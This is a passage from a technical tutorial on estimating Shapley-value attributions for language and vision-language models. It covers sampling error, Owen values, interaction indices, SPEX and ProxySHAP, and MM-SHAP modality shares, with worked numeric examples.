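calls keep the error below ε with a probability of at least 1 - δ. The error here is the length of the whole vector of errors, the square root of the sum of their squares. For the Shapley value, D is always below π², or about 9.9.

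For a 200-token prompt scored by the probability of an answer, this formula requires about 2.5 million calls for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. That is still a loose standard. If every token has the same error, it allows 0.007 per token, while the average score is at most 0.005, reached when the tokens together raise the probability from 0 to 1.

Such bounds are pessimistic because they must hold for the worst possible value function, one that jumps between its extremes from one coalition to the next. They are more useful for showing how the required number of calls grows. It is proportional to the number of players, n, and inversely proportional to the square of the total error allowed. The bound has an extra factor of log n with the sampling schemes of the original KernelSHAP or LeverageSHAP.

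*First-Order Efficiency* gives conditions under which squared error is reliably approximated by a constant divided by the number of model calls. On the order of n(log n)⁴ calls is enough for KernelSHAP, and n(log n)² for LeverageSHAP. Neither condition specifies the constant of proportionality, so they can't be used to set a budget for a particular prompt.

Li and colleagues' guarantee covers unbiased estimators, whose errors average to zero over many runs. They acknowledge that biased estimators can do much better in practice and that theory does not yet explain why. In the comparison by Fumagalli and colleagues, the basic unbiased KernelSHAP had about ten times the squared error of LeverageSHAP on the film reviews.

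### Owen values over groups of words

Another way to save calls on text is to use the grouping of words into phrases and phrases into sentences. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, averages only over orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. If "very good" is a group, the average leaves out the order "very, not, good" because "not" comes between the group's two words.

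Four of the six orders survive with that grouping, and a different four with "not very" as the group.

| Grouping | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley values) | -19 | +2 | +8 |
| not / (very good) | -19.5 | +2.25 | +8.25 |
| (not very) / good | -18.75 | +2.25 | +7.5 |

Owen values differ from Shapley values, though in this example they are close. Both add up to -9. Owen values also add up within groups, so "very" and "good" together get 10.5, the score of "very good" as a single player. But they don't preserve symmetry between words in different groups. Two words with identical effects on the classifier can get different scores if they are grouped with different words.

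Groups can be nested in a tree, with the whole text at the top and single words at the bottom. When the tree splits each group in half, exact Owen values for 128 tokens take about 11,000 model calls instead of 2^128, because only coalitions that respect the tree are needed. The number of these coalitions grows with the square of the text's length. Lopsided trees need many more calls, because a word at the end of a long chain of splits has many more possible contexts.

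The saving in computation depends on a tree that someone has to choose, and a different tree gives different scores. The partition explainer in the shap library, the standard software for SHAP, computes Owen values. Anyone who uses it on text should call the scores Owen values and report the tree.

### Long documents

Even 11,000 calls are too many when each involves thousands of tokens. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) combines a hierarchy with faster ways of running the model for question answering over long inputs.

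Their method first scores whole documents, then only the sentences in the highest-scoring documents, and finally only the words in the highest-scoring sentences. For example, 20 documents of 20 sentences with 20 words each contain 8,000 words. With 100 random orders, scoring every word takes about 800,000 calls, while scoring the 20 documents, the 40 sentences in the top two documents, and the 60 words in the top three sentences takes about 12,000. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, saves calls in the same way.

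The first step can discard documents that contain important sentences. If one sentence in a document strongly supports an answer and another strongly contradicts it, the document's ordinary Shapley score can be near zero, and neither sentence gets examined.

The other savings come from reusing earlier answers. A language model normally produces an answer one token at a time, so a 50-token answer takes 50 consecutive steps. Enouen and colleagues observe that altered versions of a prompt often lead to an answer that an earlier version has already produced. They store all the answers so far in a tree, where answers with the same opening words share a branch. For each new prompt, they check in a single step whether the model would write one of the stored answers. If not, the model writes its answer in the usual way, and they add it to the tree. This adapts a technique called speculative decoding,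 and it doesn't change the answers.

They also use Flash Attention, which computes a transformer's attention using memory that grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of its square. This let them process up to 20,000 input tokens on a single GPU. Overall, they report that explanations of individual tokens took minutes instead of hours, and explanations of documents took seconds. These techniques require control over how the model runs, so someone who only sends prompts to a commercial provider can't use them.

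TextGenSHAP's scores also differ from ordinary Shapley values. A text generator has far too many possible answers for the method to list all their probabilities, so Enouen and colleagues adapt the Shapley–Shubik index, a version of the Shapley value for voting. The method treats each token as a voter for answers and counts only increases in an answer's probability, so a token that makes an answer less likely gets no negative score for that answer. The score of -19 for "not" in the film-review example would therefore be impossible with this method.

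### Trained explainers

Another approach is to do most of the computation in advance by training a second neural network, called an amortised explainer, to predict the original model's attributions. Once trained, the explainer needs only one pass per input. FastSHAP, which Chen and colleagues list among the methods that work with any model, trains its explainer on KernelSHAP's regression objective over many inputs, so it doesn't require exact Shapley values as training examples.

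This makes sense for a classifier that has to explain thousands of predictions a day. For one-off questions about a prompt, training the explainer would take far more compute than it saves, and a new version of the model requires a new explainer. Enouen and colleagues point out that the existing methods also need a list of candidate outputs in advance, which isn't available when a model generates free text.

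A trained explainer also gives the same scores every time it is run on the same input. This consistency is not evidence of accuracy, because the network's errors are also the same on every run. Finding those errors requires comparing its scores with those from a long sampling run on some of the inputs.

### Measuring the sampling error

With the other estimators, the scores depend on the random seed, the number that determines which coalitions the software draws. In the film-review comparison, with 1,440 calls for 14 tokens, the root mean squared error in the units of the classifier's output was 0.025 for permutation sampling, 0.009 for LeverageSHAP and 0.006 for RegressionMSR. If the errors of two runs are independent and centred on the true values, a token's score would typically differ between seeds by about 1.4 times the error, which is 0.035 for permutation sampling and 0.012 for LeverageSHAP.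 About 100 calls per token is generous, and many analyses of longer prompts use fewer.

Users can measure this error for their own prompts. The most direct way is to repeat the whole calculation with several seeds and look at the spread, but this multiplies the computation. With permutation sampling, they can estimate the error of a player's score from a single run by dividing the standard deviation of the player's changes across the sampled orders by the square root of the number of orders. If the run pairs each order with its reverse, the calculation should use the average of each pair as one observation.

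A bootstrap can estimate the error in KernelSHAP's scores, even though the method has no separate changes to compare. The software resamples, with replacement, from the coalitions it has already evaluated, refits the regression and records the scores. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of each score estimates its error. This requires no further model calls, and refitting usually takes little compute. In *First-Order Efficiency*'s timings, model calls took up most of the running time for every estimator.

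On small problems, the sample may contain every coalition. The scores are then exact, but Aanes notes that the ordinary bootstrap still gives a nonzero error estimate. He tests two alternatives, one of them new, that account for the share of coalitions scored. For prompts of more than about 20 tokens, this share is negligible at ordinary sample sizes, so the correction hardly matters.

For texts of up to about 14 tokens, an analyst can skip estimation and score every coalition (16,384 for 14 tokens). Doing this for a few short inputs is also a good way to test the estimator and settings planned for longer ones.

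When comparing two words, the relevant error is the error in the difference between their scores, because errors within a run are often correlated. The Shapley values of "good" and "very" differ by 6, and the difference measured in a single random order has a standard deviation of 11.7. With ten unpaired random orders, about one run in twenty ranks "very" above "good".

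## Effects that words have only in combination

In "not very good", the Shapley values are -19 for "not", +2 for "very" and +8 for "good". The value for "good" combines the effect of "good" by itself with its effect alongside other words. Many different classifiers would produce these three values, including one that simply adds them, with no word changing the effect of another.

### Separate and joint effects

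On their own, "not" scores -6 and "good" scores 18. If the two words acted independently, "not good" would score 12, but it scores -12, so their joint effect is -24. Such joint effects are called Möbius coefficients, or Harsanyi dividends in game theory. For a group S, the coefficient is what remains of the group's score after subtracting the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it:

$$m(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

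| Words present | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | -6 | 0 | 18 | -6 | -12 | 24 | -9 |
| Möbius coefficient | -6 | 0 | 18 | 0 | -24 | 6 | -3 |

The score of any phrase is the sum of the coefficients of all the groups it contains. "Very good" scores 0 + 18 + 6 = 24, and all seven coefficients add up to -9, the score of the full phrase. The coefficients therefore hold the same information as the scores.

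The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the words involved:

- "not": -6 + 0/2 - 24/2 - 3/3 = -19
- "very": 0 + 0/2 + 6/2 - 3/3 = +2
- "good": 18 - 24/2 + 6/2 - 3/3 = +8

Shapley attribution splits the -24 equally, adding -12 to the score of "not" and -12 to the score of "good". The final scores don't show that the two halves came from one joint effect.

Möbius coefficients are complete, but they have two disadvantages as explanations. A text of n words has 2^n - 1 of them, and each measures a joint effect only with every other word removed. For example, "not" and "good" have a joint effect of -24 on their own, but -27 when "very" is also present.

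### Interaction indices

An interaction index averages a joint effect over contexts, as the Shapley value does for a single word. For words i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the joint effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

This is the amount by which the presence of one word changes the effect of adding the other. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens described in 1999, is the weighted average

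$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(S)$$

For "not" and "good", the two contexts have equal weight, so the index is the average of -24 and -27, or -25.5.

A negative interaction index can mean that one word reverses another or that the two are redundant. If each of two positive adjectives raises a review's score by 10 on its own, and both together also raise it by 10, their interaction is -10. Readers need each word's separate effect to tell these cases apart.

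The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context equal weight. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) express the difference between this index and the Shapley interaction index in terms of Möbius coefficients in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. When a pair of words has a joint effect with k other words, the Shapley index assigns the pair 1/(k + 1) of that effect and the Banzhaf index assigns it 1/2^k. With four other words, the shares are 1/5 and 1/16.

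Neither index's pair scores are meant to be added to the single-word scores. The Shapley values of the three words already sum to -9, so adding the pair scores would count the joint effects twice. Later indices avoid this. Shapley-Taylor, by Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, keeps the Möbius coefficients for single words and divides all joint effects among the pairs. Faith-Shap, by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, fits single-word and pair scores together, using KernelSHAP's weights, so that their sums come as close as possible to the coalitions' values. Faith-Banzhaf does the same but weights all coalitions equally.

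| Index | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | -19 | +2 | +8 | -1.5 | -25.5 | +4.5 | -31.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | -18.75 | +2.25 | +8.25 | -1.5 | -25.5 | +4.5 | -30.75 |
| Shapley-Taylor | -6 | 0 | +18 | -1 | -25 | +5 | -9 |
| Faith-Shap | -5.5 | +0.5 | +18.5 | -1.5 | -25.5 | +4.5 | -9 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | -5.25 | +0.75 | +18.75 | -1.5 | -25.5 | +4.5 | -8.25 |

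Adding up Faith-Shap's scores gives each partial phrase's value to within 0.5, while adding up Shapley values alone is off by 14 for "very good". In this example, the indices give nearly the same scores to pairs but different scores to single words. "Good" scores about 8 or about 18, depending on whether the index includes a share of the joint effects in its score, so a published interaction plot is hard to interpret without the name of the index.

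### How SPEX searches for combinations

A 1,000-word text has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million groups of three, so methods that list every combination up to a given size quickly become impractical. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few combinations have large effects and that each of these contains few words, usually fewer than five.

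SPEX represents the value function by its Fourier transform instead of its Möbius coefficients:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

Each combination T has a coefficient F(T), which we add if an even number of T's words are present and subtract if the number is odd. For "not very good", the coefficients are:

| Combination | none | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | all three |
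|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.125 | 9.375 | -1.125 | -4.125 | -0.375 | -6.375 | 1.125 | 0.375 |

"Not" has a positive coefficient because adding the word makes its term negative, which lowers the score. If we keep only the constant and the coefficients for "not", "good" and the pair "not, good", the sum explains 98% of the variation among the eight scores. This percentage is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average every time, and negative for anything worse. The best possible single-word scores reach 72%, and the Shapley values reach 50%.

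We can calculate the Shapley values from the same coefficients:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For "not", the formula gives -2 × (9.375 + 0.375/3) = -19. The formula includes only combinations with an odd number of words, so the coefficient for "not, good", the second largest, does not affect any word's Shapley value. The same cancellation makes it useful to pair each coalition with its complement in KernelSHAP.

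The Fourier version is also less sensitive to noise in the outputs. If each of the eight scores has an independent error of size 1, the three-word Möbius coefficient has an error of 2.8, because it adds and subtracts all eight. The Fourier coefficient averages them and has an error of 0.35.

To find the large coefficients, SPEX first sorts all the combinations into 256 random bins. It draws eight random sets of words and builds one mask for each of the 256 possible selections of these sets. A mask includes a word if the word belongs to an odd number of the selected sets. SPEX then runs the model on all 256 masked texts and applies a small Fourier transform to the outputs, which gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin.

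If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them, and a bin that contains one has a total close to that coefficient. With 100 large coefficients, each has a 68% chance of being the only large one in its bin. SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent groups of random sets, so only about 3% of the large coefficients share a bin with another large one in all three groups.

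A bin's total gives the size of a coefficient but not the words in its combination. To find them, SPEX reruns the masks with a set of words switched from present to absent or from absent to present. The coefficient changes sign if its combination contains an odd number of the switched words. Switching one word at a time would identify the combination, but a 900-word text would need 900 reruns. SPEX needs only 50 because it chooses the sets using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code.

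The code also corrects some signs that noise has reversed. In the settings Kang and colleagues used, basic decoding succeeds if the number of words in the combination plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it tolerates three wrong signs for a two-word combination and none for a five-word one. SPEX relaxes this limit by giving less weight to signs that are hard to determine. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from every bin total that includes it, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. It repeats this process until it finds no more coefficients.

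SPEX makes 39,168 model calls for a text of 467 to 973 words, with three groups of sets, 256 masks per group and 51 runs of each mask (the original and 50 reruns). The calls can all run in parallel because SPEX fixes the masks in advance. If they ran one after another at a tenth of a second each, they would take 65 minutes.

### How well SPEX reconstructs outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, and on a three-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions. The players were words in film reviews and in DROP, a dataset whose questions require counting or arithmetic. They were sentences in HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers gave every method the same number of model calls, then measured how well it predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. The table shows the average R².

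| Task and length | Model calls | SPEX | All pairs (Faith-Banzhaf) | Single words or sentences (Banzhaf) | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 21,504 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 0.82 | too slow | 0.63 | -3.94 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | too slow | 0.59 | -17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | -0.07 |
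| DROP, 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 0.48 | too slow | 0.44 | -5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 21,504 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | too slow | 0.53 | -0.31 |

Banzhaf values are a fairer comparison for SPEX than SHAP values, because they are fitted to masks that keep about half the words, as the test masks do. KernelSHAP gives more weight to coalitions close to the full and empty texts. LIME's scores were almost as accurate as the Banzhaf values.

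SPEX scores between 0.04 and 0.29 higher than Banzhaf values. It is most useful for texts too long for methods that list the combinations, which work about as well on short texts. On the reviews of 16 to 31 words, a version of Faith-Banzhaf with groups of up to three words scored 0.98, slightly above SPEX. On HotpotQA passages of 16 to 31 sentences, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

All these figures were measured on randomly masked text. Almost every random mask of a 1,000-word review keeps between 450 and 550 words, so an R² of 0.71 is little evidence of accuracy on the intact review or on small edits to it. Kang and colleagues also ran a removal test, masking the few words or sentences that each method predicted would change the output most. When texts were too long to list every pair, masking SPEX's choices changed the output more than masking those based on single-word scores.

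Kang and colleagues give two examples of what combinations can show. In one 128-sentence HotpotQA passage, the strongest three-sentence combination consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. The second example is a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP assigned the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle.

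That interpretation is plausible but untested. They did find some evidence for a similar explanation of the Llama model, which answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in a final sentence about not having stretched, even though not having stretched is a reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy, as the scores suggested it would, but only to 20.8%, so most errors remained.

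### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by also assuming that important combinations are built from smaller important ones. If three words matter together, some of the pairs and single words among them should matter too. "Not very good" fits this pattern, since the coefficients for "not" and "good" are large individually as well as for the pair.

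They tested the assumption on 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning. For each large coefficient, they removed one word at a time from the combination and checked whether the smaller combination's coefficient was also among the largest. This was true for more than 80% of the smaller combinations. But they took the coefficients from SPEX, so the check cannot detect combinations that SPEX misses.

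ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts and trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the outputs. The trees serve as a proxy for the model and take less compute to run. Each tree splits the masked texts by whether one word is present, then splits each group by another word, and so on. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. ProxySPEX can also re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the model's original outputs.

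Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, a regression that gives each word a single weight and sets weak ones to zero. They tested the methods on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA passages of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. The budget was 2 to 8 times n log₂ n calls, or roughly 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review. In this range, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's on average. ProxySPEX kept improving with more calls, while LASSO stopped improving because single-word weights can't represent joint effects.

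On sentiment and captioning, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model calls. It saved less time, running about three times faster for the sentiment classifier, because fitting trees takes longer than SPEX's decoding. SPEX did poorly at these budgets, beating LASSO only on sentiment in a removal test with 8n log₂ n calls. With a few thousand calls, single-word scores can therefore be a better choice.

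### ProxySHAP

ProxySPEX discards small coefficients, and its results describe its fitted trees, which may differ from the model. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, addresses both problems. It also fits trees to sampled outputs, but calculates the chosen interaction index directly from their leaves, without the Fourier transform.

Each leaf, or endpoint, of a tree contributes a fixed amount to every text that has certain words and lacks certain others. If a leaf adds 21 when "good" is present and "not" is absent, its Möbius terms are +21 for "good" and -21 for the pair "not, good", since adding "not" cancels the whole amount. ProxySHAP adds up these contributions over all the leaves. Two words can interact only if they appear on the same path through a tree, so most pairs get zero without any calculation. In tests on tabular data, this method was usually between two and more than ten thousand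 times faster than going through the Fourier coefficients.

ProxySHAP can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result, as RegressionMSR does for single players. This correction is reliable for single-word scores, but for combinations of k words out of n, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to n^(k-1), so with a limited number of calls it can add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of calls is much larger than n^(k-1). In a 200-word prompt, n^(k-1) is 200 for pairs and 40,000 for groups of three.

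In tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP was usually more accurate than ProxySPEX and other estimators, and its squared error was often at least ten times smaller. KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends KernelSHAP's regression to combinations, was sometimes more accurate for pairs when there were around 30 players and many model evaluations were allowed.

The results are less informative about language models than the number of datasets suggests. The only text-only task was sentiment in film reviews short enough for every coalition to be scored. The tests with more than 1,000 players used tabular data, and the models being explained were boosted trees, which gives tree proxies an advantage. ProxySPEX also ran without its usual tuning so that both methods would start from the same trees.

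The evaluations of the two proxy methods also had different goals. Butler and colleagues measured how well the explanation predicts outputs, while Thies and colleagues measured how close the estimated indices are to their exact values. Even an exact index can predict outputs poorly, as the Shapley values of "not very good" show.

### When many combinations matter

If a model's output depends on thousands of combinations of similar strength, several large coefficients land in each of SPEX's bins and decoding fails, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The problem usually shows up as a low R² on new masks, which takes some extra model calls to measure. On DROP, even SPEX left about half of the variation unexplained, so its list of combinations is at best a partial account of how the model used those passages.

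The assumption that only small combinations matter is also hard to check. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which small combinations dominated the outputs of deep-learning models, and most of the combinations SPEX recovered had fewer than five words. But SPEX is designed to find small combinations, so its own results are weak evidence that larger ones don't matter.

ProxySPEX's trees also did poorly on an artificial function that Butler and colleagues built from ten random five-player Fourier terms, with no smaller terms. No single player changes the average output of such a function, so the trees have no useful first split.

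An all-or-nothing effect is harder to detect. Suppose a model follows an instruction only if all ten of its words are present. This effect is a single Möbius coefficient, but the Fourier representation spreads it over 1,024 coefficients, each 1/1,024 of the effect's size. A random mask keeps all ten words about once in 1,024 times, so 40,000 calls would include the complete instruction about 39 times. If the instruction had 20 words, they would probably never include all of it.

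The usual accuracy test would miss this failure, because its masked inputs almost never contain the whole instruction either. An explanation could have an R² close to 1 and still leave out the reason for the model's answer to the real prompt. A simple safeguard is to compare the explanation's prediction for the intact text with the model's output.

### What longer explanations ask of the reader

For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX's explanations contained 370 coefficients on average, whereas scoring each word separately would give only 8 to 15. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, the average was 82. This drop may not mean that longer reviews are simpler, because R² also fell, from 1.00 to 0.71, and SPEX may have found fewer of the combinations that mattered.

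A list of Fourier coefficients is also hard to read, because each describes the effect of having an odd or even number of the words in a group present. Most people would find Möbius coefficients easier to understand because they describe joint effects, but converting to them can make the list longer. One Fourier coefficient for a group of five words contributes to the Möbius coefficients of all 31 groups that can be formed from those words.

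Kang et al. and Butler et al. warn that combinations are slow or difficult to interpret and call for better ways to display them. Neither group tested the explanations on readers. For a short phrase, a few pair scores may be enough. With Faith-Shap, a reader of "not very good" would see +18.5 for "good", -5.5 for "not" and -25.5 for the pair, which shows that "not" reverses the effect of "good".

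Showing only the three largest effects changes the total from -9 to -12.5. An analyst who shortens the list should report the sum of the omitted terms and calculate R² for the shortened list that readers see.

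## Models that combine text with images or sound

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and returns an output that should depend on both, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Such a model can often do well using the text alone. If "two" is the most common answer to "How many" questions in the training data, a model that always answers them with "two" will often be right without using the image. Shapley values are one way to measure how much of an output comes from each modality, or kind of input.

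An older way to measure how much a model uses an image is to remove the image and see how far accuracy falls. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, describe two cases in which this fails. In the first, a model misinterprets a photo and answers wrongly. Its answer is probably still wrong without the photo, so accuracy does not reveal that the model used it. In the second, a model judges whether a caption matches an image. Given a photo of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model reports a mismatch, and it does the same when the photo is blank. Its accuracy does not change, even though it used the original photo.

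### How MM-SHAP works

MM-SHAP measures how much each modality contributes to a model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Its players are the text tokens and rectangular patches of the image. To build a coalition, it replaces each missing token with a mask token and sets the pixels of each missing patch to zero (black). The coalition's value is the model's output on this masked input, such as the probability that the caption matches the image.

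For p players, MM-SHAP samples 2p + 1 coalitions. A typical caption and its image have about 40 players, so this takes 81 model calls, about as many as two random orders would need. The last step adds up the absolute values of the scores within each modality:

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|,\qquad \Phi_I=\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|,\qquad \text{text share}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

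If two words score +0.3 and -0.1 and three image patches score +0.2, +0.2 and -0.2, the absolute values add up to 0.4 for the text and 0.6 for the image, so the text share is 40% and the image share is 60%. Parcalabescu and Frank use absolute values because they want to know whether a model uses a token, whichever way the token moves the output. Signed sums would also make poor percentages, since a modality's total can be negative.

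They applied the measure to six models from 2019 to 2021: LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, each fine-tuned on a different task. The table gives the text shares when the models were tested on whether captions matched images. The last column covers the correct captions in VALSE, a benchmark that tests whether models can detect when a small change makes a caption wrong.

| Model | Matching captions | Random captions | VALSE |
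|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% |
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% | 41.9% |
| ALBEF (range of four versions) | 56.6–64.1% | 54.3–62.8% | 56.0–62.4% |

Of two earlier studies, one concluded that vision-language models favour text and the other that they favour images. By this measure, the balance depends on both the model and the task. LXMERT's text share, for example, was 51.5% when it answered questions about images. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 72.5% to 31% without the image, and to 8% without the text. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these drops reveal more about the task than about the model, because a question usually indicates what type of answer it needs.

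The shares barely changed with accuracy. On VALSE's counting captions, LXMERT picked the right caption over the wrong one 69.2% of the time when the numbers were small, and 42.6% when the test was designed to catch models that prefer small numbers. Its text share was 47.3% in the first case and 46.4% in the second. Parcalabescu and Frank take this as a sign that the measure is stable, but a measure that responds only weakly to what the model does would also be stable.

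### Noise that looks like use

Absolute values turn estimation error into apparent use. Suppose that an image has ten patches with no effect on the output, and that two words contribute 0.05 each. The true image share is zero. If each patch's estimated score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, its absolute value averages 0.008, so the ten patches add up to 0.08. The image share is then 0.08/0.18, or about 44%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

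| Standard deviation of the error | Model calls | Image share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | original number | 44% |
| 0.005 | 4 times as many | 29% |
| 0.001 | 100 times as many | 7% |

Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that 2p + 1 coalitions give only approximate scores for one image, but argue that the errors average out over a dataset. The errors in the signed scores would average out, because they are positive about as often as negative. But the image share is computed from absolute values, so every error on a useless patch increases it. Averaging over a thousand images like this one would give a precise estimate of 44%, but would not remove this bias.

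If the scores were pure noise, the image share would be close to the fraction of players that are image patches. MM-SHAP divides each image into about as many patches as there are text tokens, so noise pushes both shares towards 50%, which is also the result for a perfectly balanced model. CLIP's shares are very close to 50%. CLIP may well be balanced, since it was trained to match images with texts and processes the two separately until the last step. Noise alone can't explain LXMERT's change from 35.5% to 62.8%. An analyst can check for noise by repeating the calculation with several times as many coalitions and seeing whether the shares change.

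### Patch size and blank patches

Patch size affects the image share even without noise. Suppose two neighbouring patches contribute +0.3 and -0.2, and the absolute scores of the words add up to 0.5. The image share is 50%. If one larger patch covers the same area and the two effects add, its score is +0.1 and the image share falls to 17%. MM-SHAP uses smaller patches for longer texts and usually ends up with 16 patches. A longer caption can therefore change the image share by changing the patch size, even if the model uses the image in the same way.

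Black patches also carry information. Suppose a model is asked "Is it night?" about a photo of a dark street, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the photo, 0.90 for a black image and 0.50 for a grey one. With the question intact, the photo adds 0.05 compared with black and 0.45 compared with grey. Which comparison the analyst makes can depend on when the software sets pixels to zero. Zeroing the raw pixels gives black, but many models first rescale pixel values around an average, and zeroing the rescaled values gives a patch of average colour.

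The analyst also has to choose when to remove a patch. Parcalabescu and Frank change the pixels before the model processes the image. Models often compute the representation of one region partly from its surroundings, so removing a region's representation later could leave information about that region in the representations of its neighbours. Changing the pixels avoids this but can be slower, because the model has to process the image again for every coalition. On Parcalabescu and Frank's hardware, one image and caption took 2 seconds for ALBEF and 15 for LXMERT.

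### Models that generate text

A model that writes an answer token by token gives every input part a separate Shapley value for each output token. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extend MM-SHAP to this case. For output token t, they divide each input's score by the sum of the absolute scores, so that all output tokens carry equal weight. They then average over the T output tokens:

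$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad \phi_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_j^t$$

They take absolute values and compute the shares only after averaging the ratios over the output tokens. The order affects the shares, so results from the two versions are not comparable. Suppose an image patch has ratios of +0.3 and -0.3 for the two tokens of an answer, and an input word has +0.7 for both. The patch averages zero, so the image share is 0%. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) takes absolute values for each output token first, which would give the same patch 30%. Averaging first cancels some of the noise, but it hides a patch that makes one answer token more likely and another less likely.

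Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models with seven billion parameters each. When the models answered questions about images, the text received 85% of the credit in mPLUG-Owl3, 87% in BakLLaVA, 89% in LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and 97% in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. The text includes the prompt's instructions as well as the question, so some of this credit may go to wording that only sets the form of the answer.

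The text shares were 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained their answers. The drop was larger when a model reasoned before answering than when it justified an answer it had already given. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that barely used the image to answer would use it more to explain the answer. An explanation usually describes what is in the picture, so the model may need the image to write it. The explanation could then mention the right objects without showing how the model reached its answer.

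Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, compared six models on multiple-choice questions about videos. Their players are whole video frames and whole words. They replace missing frames with blank ones and missing words with white space, and use 5,000 coalitions per question. They also report a second measure, which divides each modality's total by its number of players before computing the shares, and they measure accuracy with each part of the input masked. These are the results for LLaVA-Video, a model from 2024, on 50 questions from a dataset called EgoSchema:

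| Part of the input | Share of the total | Share per player | Change in accuracy when masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 15% | 16% | -26 points |
| Question | 15% | 36% | +4 points |
| Answer options | 70% | 48% | -58 points |

The video and the question each have a 15% share of the total. The model answered 13 fewer of the 50 questions correctly when the video was masked, but two more when the question was masked. It therefore needs the video to answer about a quarter of the questions, although an analyst who saw only the 15% share would probably conclude that it neglects the video.

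One possible reason is that the effects of different words cancel. In an example from another model, words that appeared only in wrong options raised the score of the correct answer, and words that appeared in every option lowered it. Summing absolute values counts all these effects, whereas the change in accuracy depends on their net effect. The Shapley values also average over prompts with many words missing, where the video may be of little use.

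Dividing by the number of players doesn't solve the problem. VideoLLaMA3, which read up to 180 frames, had a video share of 30% on the same dataset by the first measure and 14% by the second. Taking twice as many frames from the same video would add near-duplicates that split the credit, so the share per player would fall even though the model would have no less information from the video.

Pollard and Wray also found that adding wrong options increased the video's share per player. They conclude that harder questions make models depend more on the video, but the evidence from masking is mixed. With ten extra options, masking the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score by 40 points on EgoSchema, up from 26, but by 15 points on LVBench, a dataset of long videos, down from 20.

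### Image and text as two players

The noise and the dependence on patch size both disappear if the whole image is one player and the whole text is the other. There are then only four coalitions, so four model calls give the exact Shapley values. VTRACE, the method that *Tracing the Evidence* introduces, does this for models that reason in writing before they answer. It keeps the model's original response fixed and measures how far the log-probability of that response falls when padding replaces the image (D_I), the text (D_T) or both (D_IT). The image's Shapley value is

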